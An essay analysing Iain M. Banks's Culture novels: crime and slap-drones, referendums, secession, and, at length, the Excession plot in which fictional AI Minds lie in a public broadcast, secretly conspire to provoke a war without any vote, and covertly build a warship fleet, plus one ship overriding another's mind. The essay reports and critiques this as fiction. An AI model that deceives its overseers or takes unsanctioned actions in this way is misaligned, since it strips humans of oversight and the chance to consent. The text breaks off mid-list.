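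In the essay, education lasts for life and is most intense in the first tenth. It teaches people that they are lucky, that others still suffer, and that their comfort has to be maintained. Children usually grow up in loose, semi-communal households with plenty of aunts, uncles and cousins, so more than one adult is likely to notice if something goes wrong.

Norman adds that the Culture has altered its people's genes to remove antisocial and prejudiced traits. Banks's essay mentions thousands of alterations, but the ones it describes concern health, the senses, intelligence, pain and pleasure, and none removes such traits. The drug glands may partly have that effect. The New Atlantis argues that rage and resentment can hardly become habits in people who can secrete drugs to improve their mood whenever they like.

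### Manners

The Culture relies on manners to govern much of what other societies regulate. For example, individual Plates often have guidelines on how much air travel is appropriate, and Banks insisted that these are manners, not "anything as crude as laws". If someone behaves badly, others may stop speaking to him or inviting him anywhere, and may publish sarcastic anonymous articles about him on the information network.

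Being shunned is a heavier penalty than it sounds, because other people's company is one of the few things a citizen cannot order from the Hub. Gurgeh, who went to Azad to escape disgrace, calls the loss of that company "social death".

But gossip is an unreliable way to tell the guilty from the merely unpopular. An anonymous article needs no proof, and its target cannot question the writer. Shunning also works best in a village, where the offender has to keep living among the people who shun him. Orbitals are far larger, and up to a tenth of the Culture may be travelling in space at any time, so an outcast could start again somewhere people had not read the articles about him.

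Minds use the same penalty on one another. In *Excession*, a ship called the Grey Area reads people's minds without their consent and uses what it learns to track down, torture and kill fascists. Human Iterations' *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* (2008) calls it the most despised and ostracised starship in the Culture's history, but the other ships' contempt has not made it stop.

### Getting away with it

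The second reason Gurgeh gives Hamin for the lack of crime is that it is hard to get away with anything "when everybody had a terminal". The terminal that takes a citizen's orders also connects him to a Mind that, according to The New Atlantis, monitors every inhabitant of its ship or Orbital. The terminal can also bring help. Norman calls it a safety net and gives the example of Diziet Sma, the narrator of *The State of the Art*, who uses hers to call the Minds while trying to save a friend from murder on Earth.

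Human Iterations argues from an anarchist perspective that aggression is "effectively outlawed" wherever anyone can record anything and transmit it freely, because people can then refuse to deal with an aggressor. On this view, free association is the most diffuse police system possible. This describes equals who watch each other, but a Hub sees far more of its citizens than they see of it. That inequality also matters to the argument over who rules.

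The monitoring has limits. Citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening to their conversations, and according to The New Atlantis the Minds comply, "at least temporarily". The Culture also treats the contents of a brain as private. A careful murderer could therefore ask for privacy and plan the killing in his head, though his victim would also have a terminal. The certainty of being caught mainly deters people who think ahead, and by Gurgeh's account the remaining crimes are impulsive.

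Another weakness is that surveillance protects the public only when whoever holds the evidence wants to use it for that purpose. While Gurgeh explains all this to Hamin, he is getting away with his own cheating, because the drone that recorded it never published the recording.

### A companion for three centuries

The worst crime in the Culture is murder, which Banks defined as irretrievable brain-death or, for an AI, the total loss of its personality. The Culture offers the killer treatment, which he can presumably turn down, and assigns him a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never murders again. People who are violent but have not killed get something less severe. According to The Culture Wiki, a slap-drone may distract the person it follows or deflect a blow, and usually has the authority to knock him unconscious.

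Culture people live so long that someone who killed at fifty could have a drone at his side for three centuries or more. He may keep his house, comforts and freedom to travel. But moving to another Orbital will no longer help him escape his reputation, because the drone will go with him and everyone who sees it will know why it is there.

It is unclear who would take the job of slap-drone. The New Atlantis calls the slap-drone a small sentient robot, while Heath writes of "semi-intelligent drones". If it is a person with a citizen's rights, it has accepted very long guard duty, unless several drones take turns. If it is as simple as the factory machines, a machine that cannot think decides when to knock a citizen out.

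Norman says murder is technically the only act that would make the Minds intervene against an ordinary citizen. The essay describes several others, some more specifically than the rest.

| Case in the essay | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A parent maltreats a child, which includes denying it an education | People close to them supervise the child's later development | Those people, usually with a Mind's help and subject to a small-scale vote |
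| Someone is violent | A milder version of the slap-drone | Not stated |
| Someone commits murder | An offer of treatment, and a slap-drone for life | Not stated |
| Someone flies off to rule a backward planet | Contact follows and prevents any harm | Contact |
| An AI has a serious personality problem | It chooses between redesign, a smaller role and exile | Not stated |

### Would-be emperors and faulty machines

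Banks wrote that one of the few rules the Culture follows with any precision is that people should have access to power in inverse proportion to their desire for it. The Culture steers most megalomaniacs into very complicated games. Some of these take up entire Orbitals, but most run in virtual reality. At the deepest level, returning takes real effort, and players can forget that the outside world exists. They enter by choice, but once they have forgotten, the game confines them more thoroughly than a slap-drone confines a murderer.

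Others refuse the games and leave for a civilisation that offers the rewards they want. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too big an advantage over the locals. Contact also finds work for a few of these apparently antisocial people, mostly in Special Circumstances.

The way the Culture creates AIs leaves a small number of them with similar personality problems. Such a machine may cooperate in its redesign, accept a more limited role, or go into exile under similar constraints. This policy helps explain why Gurgeh believed the cover story of his blackmailer, Mawhrin-Skel.

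The Culture treats faulty AIs more harshly than murderers in one respect. A murderer can apparently refuse treatment and remain a citizen with the same personality, as long as a slap-drone follows him. A faulty AI that wants to stay as it is has to give up part of its role or leave. Neither the AI nor the man whom Contact follows to his backward planet need have hurt anyone, so by 1994 Banks had already allowed the Culture to restrain people for what they might do.

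### Lededje's plan

In *Surface Detail* (2010), the Culture assigns a slap-drone to Lededje Y'breq because she intends to kill Joiler Veppers, the richest man in her society. Veppers had owned her since birth because her father owed a debt, and he murdered her. Years earlier, a Culture ship had secretly given her a neural lace, a device that records a person's mind. When she died, it transmitted her memories and personality to the nearest Culture ship. She woke there in a new body, and the ship tried to dissuade her from going home to kill him.

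The Culture's gentler methods do not work on Lededje. She has a strong motive, she grew up as someone's property in another civilisation, and she has no friends in the Culture who could shun her.

A murderer is given a slap-drone after killing someone, whereas Lededje is given one because she plans to kill. The evidence for her plan is good, since she announced it herself and means it. English magistrates can also restrain a person who has committed no offence, by binding them over, if they find a real risk of violence. Lededje can only argue with a ship, but magistrates have to hear evidence and spell out what the person must not do. Their order normally lasts no more than a year, and the person can appeal to a higher court.

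States that forbid private revenge offer to try the culprit instead. The Culture will not act against Veppers on Lededje's behalf, partly because he is so important at home, and she is shocked that his money "protects him even here". Abigail Nussbaum, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, argues that this refusal moves Lededje to seek vengeance, and regrets that Banks did not make more of it.

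The Culture can fairly argue that Veppers is not one of its citizens, that it does not govern his society, and that his death at the hands of someone arriving from the Culture could cause a diplomatic crisis. A Culture agent sets out to intercept Lededje to prevent such a crisis. The restraint therefore serves both to keep a man alive and to keep the Culture out of trouble, and it is unclear which purpose justified the drone. Even the 1994 definition of murder is hard to apply here, because it depends on the death being irretrievable, and the Culture has just brought Lededje back to life.

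The restraint eventually fails. The Culture assigns her a ship with what Gizmodo's review calls "appallingly good manners", but she goes home with a much ruder warship, the Falling Outside the Normal Moral Constraints, which does not promise to let her kill anybody. No slap-drone saves Veppers when she confronts him. According to the fan-written site TV Tropes, the Culture has by then given her permission to kill him if he will not surrender peacefully, and she gets her revenge by proxy.

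A licence for Lededje to kill Veppers makes sense only if the Culture could otherwise forbid her to do it. She had wanted him dead all along, but the Culture's view of him changed when he turned out to be deeply involved in running virtual hells.

### Law under another name

Heath thinks the slap-drone removes the need for a criminal justice system because it "reduces recidivism to zero" and the prospect of lifelong supervision deters other people from crime. He calls this a plausible extension of the ankle bracelets that courts already use to monitor offenders. Removing the need for criminal justice takes away a central function of the state, which helps to explain how the Culture can do without one.

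The first part of this is nearly true by definition, since Banks invented a drone that never fails, but it explains why the Culture needs no prisons. If the only purpose of locking up a murderer is to protect other people, the drone protects them better and lets him live at home. The deterrent is less convincing because, as with terminals, someone who kills in a rage isn't thinking about the next three centuries.

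The comparison with ankle bracelets counts against Heath's conclusion. A bracelet only tracks its wearer's location. Somebody else has to decide who wears one, and the police have to fetch anyone who breaks the conditions. The slap-drone replaces the police and the prison, but somebody still has to decide whom it should follow.

Recordings would usually show who killed whom, but that would not settle every case. Suppose a woman of 380 asks a friend to help her die, and he does. Her brain-death is irretrievable, and the essay's definition does not mention consent, self-defence or accident. Either the friend gets a drone for the rest of his life, or someone acts as a court and judges that he should not.

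Damnjanović writes that the Culture has "no apparatus of coercion", a few lines after describing the slap-drone as its most extreme penalty. These statements can hardly both be right. Heath notes that the Culture assigns the drone without the offender's consent, and a machine that can knock a man unconscious is coercing him, even if it is usually polite. Banks partly admitted this when he called the arrangement "punishment, if you will". In a passage on funerals in the same essay, he wrote that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", but that cannot be true of a murderer's drone.

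The drone is coercive but may still be justified. Most people, including many anarchists, would accept some force to stop a second murder, and being followed by a drone for three centuries is gentler than life in a cell. Norman's conclusion that the Culture has kept the functions of a state fits the evidence better than Heath's view that it has given up this one. Banks seems to have enjoyed the Culture's evasions on the subject. In *Use of Weapons*, when Sma says she has her orders, a companion reminds her that they don't have orders, only "agreed-on courses of action".

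The Culture lacks most of the legal procedures that protect the accused. In the essay, Banks does not say who assigns a murderer's drone, what proof they need, or whether the murderer can ask for a review after a century without reoffending. He does describe a procedure for helping a maltreated child, in which people who know the family act with a Mind's help and answer to a local vote. If the Culture handled murder cases this way, the voters would act as a jury, whereas a Hub left to decide them would act as a judge.

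## Referendums, secession and the right to leave

The small local vote that oversees the care of a maltreated child is part of a wider system of referendums. In his 1994 essay, Banks wrote that politics in the Culture consists of these referendums, which anyone may propose on any subject at any time. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who "may reasonably claim to be affected" can vote. He mentioned no parliament, parties or elected officials.

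The right to call a ballot, taken literally, would give citizens far more votes than they could follow. If each of the Culture's thirty trillion citizens proposed one Culture-wide vote in a four-hundred-year life, about 200 million new ballots would open every day. Even if people voted only on proposals from their own Orbital, residents of a full one would face more than 340,000 a day. Banks did not mention a quorum or a minimum number of supporters, so presumably most proposals fail because nobody takes any notice, and small groups of enthusiasts decide many of the others.

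Banks thought individuals had the most influence before a vote, when people argue over the issue on the information network. A Mind's vote counts no more than anyone else's, but a Hub can talk to billions of people at once and is very well placed to win an argument. After the vote, the Hub or another machine usually carries out the decision. People who want power for its own sake can get little of it, because its levers are "extremely widely distributed, and very short".

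Banks conceded that passengers can usefully vote on less aboard a starship, because its mind and structure are one, though "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest adding parkland or making a detour to watch a supernova. The ship is its Mind's body, so a vote to change course is a vote on where another citizen should go, and few people would let their friends decide that for them by majority.

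That is a fair reason for letting a small ship choose its route. It is less convincing on a General Systems Vehicle, where the "guests" may be millions of people who have lived there all their lives. A ship may also grant a request because it likes supernovas, so its passengers would learn whether their vote counted only when they and the ship wanted different things.

Damnjanović writes that the Culture "makes all the decisions democratically", but adds in a footnote that *Excession* somewhat undermines this idea, because some Minds in the novel act on important matters without a vote. The passage about ships had already qualified this claim two years before the novel appeared. Foreigners also cannot vote, although a decision to interfere with their society may affect them far more than it affects anyone in the Culture.

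### The pylons on Masaq'

*Look to Windward* gives the fullest account of a local vote. As Norman retells it, Bregan Latrey, a resident of the Orbital Masaq', decides that a stretch of wilderness needs a cable-car system. The Hub refuses to build one because it designed the place as a wilderness, but it tells him to build one himself and gives him manufacturing capacity and design time. He gathers volunteers and starts putting up pylons. A group called the Preservationeers objects and begins to undo the work.

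The Hub then steps in to arbitrate, and the voting starts. At first only people in the area of the pylons can take part, but the campaign widens until potentially anyone on Masaq' can join. At some stages people vote on who will be allowed to vote. Latrey eventually wins permission to finish his miles of pylons, provided that he doesn't do the same thing anywhere else.

The comedy rests on a real difficulty that political theorists call the boundary problem. Suppose 1,000 people live beside the wilderness and 600 oppose the cable cars, while 9,000 people visit it and 6,000 are in favour. If only residents vote, Latrey loses by 600 to 400. If visitors vote too, he wins by 6,400 to 3,600. Both groups can reasonably claim that the outcome affects them. A ballot on whether to include the visitors doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must first decide whether visitors can vote in that ballot.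 Banks's rule about affected people doesn't specify who judges their claims, and whoever does so can sometimes decide the result.

The Hub also influenced the dispute before anyone voted. It did not require Latrey to win a ballot before he began, so his opponents had to organise against pylons that already existed. If the Hub had withheld its factories until the neighbours agreed, the Preservationeers would have had the advantage. Still, the Hub had disliked the project from the beginning and accepted a result it presumably didn't want, which is better evidence that the vote worked than many examples of ships agreeing to visit supernovas.

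Norman attributes this story to Kabe in one place and to the Hub's avatar, a body through which the Hub talks to people, in another. He says the avatar remarks that democracy in action "can be an unpretty sight". If the avatar also tells the rest of the story, readers learn about the Hub's good behaviour mainly from the Hub itself.

### Why space should favour rebels

Voters who lose in the Culture may be able to leave and take their home with them. Banks based this possibility on a theory that the nature of space determines which civilisations will thrive there. People on a planet think of power in terms of territory, because they live on a surface that armies can occupy. In space, he argued, our present systems of power could not last long, for these reasons:

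1. A ship or habitat has to supply nearly all its own needs in order to survive.
2. A state or company therefore has a weak hold on the inhabitants when their wishes conflict with its demands.
3. On a planet, the authorities can surround a rebel district and besiege it. In space, rebels are much harder to control, especially if they live on ships or in habitats that can move.
4. The authorities can still destroy a fragile habitat, but then they lose everything it might have contributed to their economy.
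5. Killing rebels to frighten the rest usually backfires. If a large population contains a hundred rebels and the state kills them all, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day.
6. Breakaway ships and habitats therefore become independent sooner or later, and deal with one another only loosely.
7. Inside each one, vacuum threatens everybody, so people who live there for generations come to rely on one another and to treat property differently from people on planets.

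Steps 6 and 7 give the two halves of his formula, "socialism within, anarchy without". He claimed that the long-run result does not depend on the settlers' original economic system. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017), an essay on the science-fiction site Tor.com, calls the optimism here "almost breathtaking".

Banks was slightly more careful than Damnjanović suggests in reading him as believing that life in space will necessarily dissolve hierarchies. He called a degree of anarchy "arguably inevitable and anyway preferable", excepted the most dedicated tyrannies from his arithmetic about rebels, and admitted that the breakaway is the point at which it is easiest to imagine history going the other way. He even assumed that the authorities had already won at least once. But he thought the opportunity would recur, and that "the progressive elements need only triumph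 once", whereas repression has to win every time.

This is an argument about probability. If each uprising has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* uprisings succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the rebels have a one-in-ten chance of winning each time, they have about a 90 per cent chance of winning at least once in 22 attempts. But governments learn from uprisings too. If better surveillance halved the rebels' chances after every defeat, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, their chance of ever winning would stay below 20 per cent however often they tried. Winning once may also not keep them free, since a free habitat can lose a later war or acquire a tyrant of its own.

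Mobility helps ships more than it helps most of the population. An Orbital stays in orbit around its star and is far too large to hide. The Culture Wiki records that during the war with the Idirans, deliberate attacks made two stars explode and killed billions. In *Consider Phlebas*, the Culture itself destroys the evacuated Orbital Vavatch to stop the Idirans from taking it. The fourth step in Banks's argument assumes that an attacker wants a habitat's economic output, but an attacker who only wants to deny that output to somebody else has much less reason to spare the habitat.

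The last step has a different weakness, which is that dependence on a ship is evidently compatible with more than one kind of politics. Several hundred men on a British warship in 1800 depended on one another for months in a dangerous environment, and their captain could have them flogged. Some pirate crews a century earlier faced similar dangers but elected their captains and shared out the plunder by agreement. Banks could fairly answer that sailors went home eventually and that naval captains had a state behind them, whereas he was writing about people who live in space for generations. But someone in every habitat controls the air supply, and that person might find it easier to rule there than on a planet, where no one controls the air.

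Mutual dependence may explain how the Culture became socialist, but something else must keep it socialist. The first settlers needed one another to keep their machinery working. By the time of the novels, passengers need their ship for everything, and the ship can run without them.

### The vote for war

The biggest test of the right to secede was the Idiran War. According to the essay, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight. Most chose war, while the minority "simply declared itself neutral" and became known as the Peace faction.

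Banks wrote that millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems still belonged to fragments of this faction long after the war. Part of the faction had already rejoined by then, so these figures count only the remainder. Even a hundred half-full Orbitals would house 2.5 trillion people. Many stayed away because the majority would not give up the future use of force.

States facing a dangerous enemy don't usually let provinces declare themselves neutral. Banks mentioned no attempt to hold on to the pacifist Orbitals, though the majority could have argued that they would benefit from a victory others died for. Their departure fits his theory that nobody can keep a ship in a union against its will, but it is equally consistent with the majority having been able to use force but thinking it wrong.

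Banks put the split "just before" the war. The Culture Wiki dates it to 1310 and the official start of the war to 1327, so dissenters had seventeen years to move. For people who live up to four centuries, that is roughly like three or four years for us. The wiki also records that in 1289 the Culture built its first genuine warship in five centuries, so rearmament began 21 years before the split.

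Counting votes by ships and habitats can give a different result from counting individual votes. For example, three habitats might have a hundred voters each. If two choose war by 51 to 49 and the third chooses peace by 90 to 10, war wins by two habitats to one, although 188 of the 300 people voted for peace. The third habitat can leave, but the 98 peace voters in the other two have to move if they want to stay out of the war.

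If 49 per cent of the people on a full Orbital were outvoted and wanted to leave, 24.5 billion people would need transport, enough to fill 2,450 ships carrying ten million passengers each. The Culture probably had enough ships, but Banks did not describe what happened to people who were outvoted by the rest of their habitat. He also did not explain whether a ship's vote was a count of everyone on board or the decision of its Mind.

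### Groups that went their own way

The Peace faction is one of several splinter groups known collectively as the Ulterior. Another, in *Excession*, is the Zetetic Elench, whose members travel in search of the unknown and hope it will change them, whereas the Culture generally prefers to change others. When an object of baffling power appears in the novel, the Elench "sends ships determined to make contact", according to SciFi Mind's *Excession by Iain M. Banks*, while the Culture's Minds want only to watch.

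In the novel, a Culture ship, the Fate Amenable To Change, has also reached the object, and other Minds have advised it very forcefully to do nothing beyond the usual measurements. In the passage that Damnjanović quotes, the ship could disobey in theory, since "it was its own ship", but in practice it has to listen to those who know better. The Elench are independent, so they are not bound by such advice. Secession therefore lets two groups try opposite policies without either having to win a vote.

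Leaving settles a disagreement well when each group bears the consequences of its own choices, so it suits arguments about how to live better than arguments about a shared danger. Contact with something more powerful than any known civilisation might affect everyone in the galaxy, including people who had no say in the Elench's decision.

*The Hydrogen Sonata* describes a larger departure, that of the Gzilt, who took part in the talks that founded the Culture but chose not to join, and are now about to Sublime. Their holy book, which has guided them towards this step, seems to be a hoax by another civilisation. A vote to leave doesn't mean much if somebody has lied to the voters about why they should go, so some in the Culture wonder whether the Gzilt are choosing freely.

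The critic Sara Martin asks whether the Gzilt's departure also comments indirectly on Scottish independence. The dates make this barely possible. The Scottish National Party had promised a referendum while Banks was writing, but the British and Scottish governments did not agree its terms until October 2012, the month the novel came out. Banks died fifteen months before the vote. According to Norman, he wanted independence because it was the only way Scotland could escape Conservative governments it had not voted for. The Peace faction, whose members left because they had been outvoted, fits that motive better than the Gzilt do, but Banks had invented it decades before the referendum.

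### What a passenger can take away

An individual can also leave the Culture, but on much worse terms. He gives up its technology, and Contact supervises his arrival elsewhere. Banks wrote that Contact can also interfere later if it sees fit, so the Culture still watches a harmless person who has rejected it and only wants to be left alone.

In a passage that Damnjanović quotes, the narrator of "A Gift from the Culture" explains that he left the Culture because it bored him, and because Contact's wish to improve other societies sometimes led it to start wars and assassinate people. In his new home he runs up gambling debts, and criminals use them to force him to shoot down a starship. They need him because the gun comes from the Culture and works only for its people, and his body still identifies him as one of them. He has given up the Culture's protection, and Contact neither rescues him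 nor stops him.

In *The State of the Art*, Linter decides to stay on Earth when his ship leaves. His friend Diziet Sma thinks he is making a terrible mistake, but the ship does not force him back on board, and he later dies after a street attack in New York. In both stories, people are free to leave, even when leaving ends badly for them.

Most people who are unhappy with a ship can move to another ship or an Orbital without giving up their citizenship. Norman considers such travel completely free and relatively easy. In the essay, the terms for leaving differ greatly depending on who wants to go.

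| Who leaves | What they keep | What they lose | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship | Its engines, factories and knowledge | Its place in the Culture | Pressure from other ships |
| An Orbital | Its land, factories and Hub | Its place in the Culture | A Hub that disagrees, or an enemy it cannot outrun |
| A person who moves within the Culture | Everything a citizen can have | A home and neighbours | The lack of a ship willing to carry them |
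| A person who leaves the Culture | An altered body and a good education | The Culture's technology | Contact, if it chooses to interfere |

A ship can leave the Culture without giving up its home, but its passengers can do so only if the ship agrees with them. Suppose every human on a GSV wants to join the Peace faction but the ship wants to fight. Even if they vote unanimously for neutrality, they have to find somewhere else to live, because the ship is the Mind's body and they cannot take it away. If the ship wants peace and the humans want war, it can secede with its factories and library, and the humans again have to leave.

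A dissatisfied group could ask for a new vessel without a Mind, since Banks allowed even megalomaniacs to have such ships. The group could govern itself there, but it would have to get the vessel from a factory that a Mind probably runs, and then manage without the intelligence that had done nearly everything for it. None of the novels follows such a group.

Even so, the chance to move gives passengers some influence. The New Atlantis describes a Mind as monitoring its inhabitants "to ensure contentment", and Minds judge one another partly by how well they treat the people in their care. A ship that everyone wanted to leave would therefore lose its good reputation, but only that. A government that drives people away loses their taxes and labour. A Culture ship needs neither, so it has no material reason to keep unhappy passengers on board or to change its behaviour to make them stay. Critics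 of the Minds disagree about whether a right to leave on these terms answers the charge of dictatorship.

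## The secret conspiracy of Minds in Excession, 1996

In *Excession*, a few Minds try to start a war without consulting anyone else. Centuries earlier, the Culture's ships and habitats had voted on whether to fight the Idiran War. The earlier novels mostly kept the Minds in the background, but this one reproduces their messages to one another, so it is the best evidence in the series for how they behave among themselves.

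### "The ship lied"

The story begins with a log of signals between ships, which BingeBooks reprints. A Contact ship, the Fate Amenable To Change, finds something in deep space and warns a larger ship, in code and on a narrow beam, of a "potentially jeopardising" anomaly. It then broadcasts openly that it was mistaken, saying "Panic over" and promising a full report in "High Embarrassment Factor code". Another ship, the Honest Mistake, forwards the log to the Grey Area and explains that the Fate Amenable To Change lied in its last signal for good reason.

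The Excession of the title is a perfectly black sphere that seems to be older than the universe. It has mass but does not bend space as mass should, and it resists every attempt to probe it. The Minds fear that it is an Outside Context Problem, a threat that a civilisation cannot prepare for because nothing in its experience suggests such a thing exists. Banks's example is a prosperous island people who see an iron steamship enter their bay. He took the idea partly from the computer game *Civilization*, in which an opponent's battleship can turn up while the player still has wooden sailing ships.

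Anyone who believed the broadcast was misinformed about what may have been the most important discovery in the Culture's history. Anyone in the Culture can call a referendum on anything, but they would have to know the Excession existed to call one on it.

### Bait for the Affront

A group of senior Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the response. TV Tropes describes it as an informal think tank, while OpenFiction's *Interesting Times Gang* calls it a secretive committee of Special Circumstances. Both may be right, because in a society without official posts, an informal group can do a committee's work if everyone listens to it. The Gang is unelected, but according to OpenFiction it is probably the most respected group of Minds to confer in this way since the Idiran War.

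Several of the ships in the story are not what they seem.

| Ship | What it appears to be | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Fate Amenable To Change | A Contact ship that raised a false alarm | Watching the Excession |
| Attitude Adjuster | A disgruntled warship that has sided with the Affront | Luring the Affront into a war on behalf of other Minds |
| Grey Area | An outcast among ships | Answering a summons from the Gang |
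| Sleeper Service | A harmless eccentric that has left the Culture | Working with Special Circumstances and hiding a war fleet |

The Affront are a fast-expanding species who torment the peoples they rule, as well as their own females and junior males. Another species gave them the name as a criticism, and they adopted it as a compliment. But they are also funny, hospitable and apparently sincere in wanting good relations with the Culture, so the Culture could not attack them, even to protect their victims, without looking like the aggressor.

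Some of the Minds decided to make the Affront attack first. Any ambitious power would want the Excession, but the Affront needed better ships to seize it. With the Attitude Adjuster's help, a faction of the Affront captured the mothballed warships that the Culture stored at Pittance and set out to claim the Excession. The theft gave the Culture a reason to fight a war it would almost certainly win, after which it could end the Affront's customs.

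Summaries of the novel disagree about who was responsible for the conspiracy. According to SciFi Mind, the Affront started it with a disgruntled ship, which is how it must have looked to the Affront. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, blames the whole Interesting Times Gang. That is probably too broad, since TV Tropes attributes the plot to "rogue Minds" and the novel has Minds both supporting and opposing it.

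Other Minds grew suspicious while the plot was under way. A review on Dragonmount describes one group conspiring, another trying to expose it, and a further Mind pursuing its own agenda. The warship Killing Time asked other ships to keep a copy of its mind, then launched a suicidal attack on the stolen fleet. It broke into the Attitude Adjuster's mind and drove that ship to kill itself.

The Sleeper Service then arrived with a secret fleet and sent it against the threat. The Excession responded with a wave of destructive energy. In desperation, the Sleeper Service transmitted a complete copy of its personality into the object, and the wave stopped. The Excession vanished, and the short war ended with the Affront no better or worse off than before. The plotters had failed and were "apparently punished", according to TV Tropes. Because the site catalogues the novel so closely, the word "apparently"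 suggests that they faced nothing like a public trial.

### Too slow to be asked

Hardly any humans know about this. Fetlińska writes that the machines deal with serious matters "of which the biological population is blissfully ignorant". She quotes a passage in which human schemes amount to practical jokes, petty jealousies and unrequited love, while Minds hide the discovery of whole civilisations from one another or try to alter the course of a developed culture.

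Part of the reason is speed. In one scene a drone checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and reflects at some length on its position in 1,853 milliseconds, and a Mind is far quicker than a drone. Fetlińska cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that transistors work on a timescale ten million times shorter than that of neurons. If Minds outpaced people by that factor, a one-minute conversation between them would equal nineteen years of human discussion. A human who joined in would have time for only a few sentences before the Minds finished.

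But this does not explain why nobody consulted the humans. Minds think quickly, but their ships take time to travel. Even the Sleeper Service, which astonishes the ship following it by reaching 233,000 times the speed of light, would need about a day and a half at that speed to cover a thousand light years, which is enough time for a quick ballot. The Culture also already knew about the Affront's cruelty, since it had a human diplomat, Byr Genar-Hofoen, living among them. The plotters could have argued openly for war years earlier. They presumably did not because a debate would have warned the Affront, and because they might have lost the vote.

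In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh complains that the individual is obsolete: "We don't matter, so we're safe." Norman disagrees, because people in the Culture are free to do almost anything short of murder. Both have a point, since a citizen of the Culture can live more or less as he pleases, but in *Excession* he has no influence on whether his civilisation goes to war.

A quarrel between two humans does affect the Culture's response to an unknown power, but only because a Mind feels guilty about them. The ship Sleeper Service refuses to help unless Genar-Hofoen comes to see Dajeil, his former lover, who has lived alone on board for forty years. Each was pregnant by the other when he was unfaithful to her. She attacked him and killed the child he was carrying, then suspended her own pregnancy and withdrew from the world. The ship had let the affair develop and blamed itself for how it ended.

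When Dajeil says she does not want to see Genar-Hofoen, the ship's avatar cries, "But I brought him all this way!" She is free to refuse, and she later decides for herself to have her child. Humans in the novel can say no to a Mind about their own lives, but nobody gives them that choice about the war.

### Advice and blame

The Fate Amenable To Change was an independent ship, so in theory it could ignore the advice to leave the Excession alone. In the passage Damnjanović quotes, it thinks of this arrangement as "Collective responsibility. Also known as sharing the blame."

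The joke shows how Minds can control one another without giving orders. If something goes wrong, a ship that followed the advice shares the blame with everyone who gave it, while a ship that sent in a probe instead bears the blame alone, in front of Minds with perfect memories who may live for thousands of years. The advice was also sensible. In the opening chapter, something overruns a ship of the Elench, the Culture's more adventurous offshoot, and tells one of the ship's drones that the Elench had "insisted upon invasionary contact".

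The same habit would also help a conspirator, because ships used to trusting the Gang may not ask which of its members wanted them out of the way.

There are traces of more formal rules. TV Tropes picks out a line that refers to "allowed subterfuges" and a "post-debacle steering committee report following the Azadian matter". This implies that somebody reviewed the Culture's intervention in the Empire of Azad and considered at least part of it a debacle, although the ship that took Gurgeh home told him only that the Empire fell apart by itself. The line parodies bureaucracy, but it suggests that Minds hold inquiries into their failures and set rules for later operations that limit deception while still permitting some of it.

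### The Grey Area

Minds in the novel punish one of their own for reading people's minds, not for plotting a war. Other ships shun the offender, the Grey Area, and call it Meatfucker. According to a passage that Fetlińska quotes, thought and memory are "practically the only form of private property the Culture recognized", and even thinking about reading somebody else's mind is "the ultimate in bad manners".

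One of the war criminals the Grey Area tortures is a retired soldier who took part in a genocide. It makes him live through the agonising death of one of his victims, which seems to last for days. He wakes briefly in his bedroom, finds that only seconds have passed, and begins to die as somebody else. This goes on until his hearts fail.

TV Tropes attributes the taboo to the difference in power. A Mind could read or rewrite a human brain so easily that doing so at all means taking advantage of someone helpless. The ban may therefore be humans' most important protection against Minds, since a Mind that ignored it could change how people voted without tampering with the ballots. Minds enforce the ban on one another as a matter of manners, and humans cannot enforce it.

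Social disapproval seems to restrain nearly every Mind. The Grey Area is notorious as the only one that reads people's minds without permission, and the fear of being treated like it may deter thousands of other ships. But the Grey Area itself carries on. Some Minds argue about whether it still belongs to the Culture, but none of them tries to stop it. It has tortured a man to death, and its only punishment is a rude name. In *Surface Detail*, by contrast, Lededje gets a slap-drone merely for planning to kill one guilty man outside the Culture.

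Even that penalty lapses when the ship might be useful. In the opening signals, the Honest Mistake tells the Grey Area that the Minds dealing with the Excession "may want your help, at any price".

### Whose remorse?

The Killing Time has control of the Attitude Adjuster's mind when the Attitude Adjuster destroys itself. The death at first looks like a clearer case of conscience, because the ship looks back on what it has done, decides that it has gone too far to be forgiven, and tears itself apart. *Excess & Accessibility* (2013), a blog post on the novel, calls it a masterstroke that Banks never quite spells out the Killing Time's control. Readers see the scene from inside the victim, as a monologue of remorse and despair, which the post argues is both a fiction produced by the attacker and the ship's real experience.

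Nobody can tell whether the Attitude Adjuster regretted the plot or whether the Killing Time put the regret there. The attack also comes close to the Grey Area's practice of breaking into minds. TV Tropes notes that the taboo on this applies at least when the victim is a living creature, so a warship is apparently allowed to do it to another ship. The most extreme remorse in the novel is poor evidence that shame restrains Minds, because a weapon may have caused it.

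### Eighty thousand warships

The Sleeper Service is a General Systems Vehicle that has officially left the Culture to follow its hobby. Most of its passengers are people who have chosen to sleep for years or centuries. With their permission, it arranges their sleeping bodies in life-size copies of famous paintings and battle scenes. Other Minds call such ships Eccentrics and mostly leave them alone, but they have another ship follow this one.

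The ship's eccentricity is largely a disguise. It has converted its spare mass into engines and built more than 80,000 warships, the smallest of which can destroy a planet. If the work took the forty years that Dajeil spent on board, the ship averaged five or six warships a day. The sleepers had agreed to their poses, but nobody told them the ship was building an arsenal.

This fleet did more than anything else to stop the plotters' war, since the Affront had no hope of fighting it with the ships from Pittance. It was also a far larger secret than the plot. Special Circumstances had its own ship among the Eccentrics, but according to TV Tropes, no one had considered that the ship might be building a fleet. If so, one Mind had given itself the power to destroy tens of thousands of worlds, without a vote and perhaps without advice from other Minds.

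Its intervention was not an obvious success either. The Excession apparently took the approaching warships for an attack, and its response might have destroyed far more than the Affront could have.

### The case for the war

The plotters had an argument, and it is not a stupid one:

1. The Affront cause immense suffering, and they are spreading.
2. They will not give up cruelty by themselves, because they enjoy it.
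3. The Culture could defeat them and make them stop.
4. If the Culture attacked first, other civilisations would see it as the aggressor.
5. So the Affront must appear to start the war.

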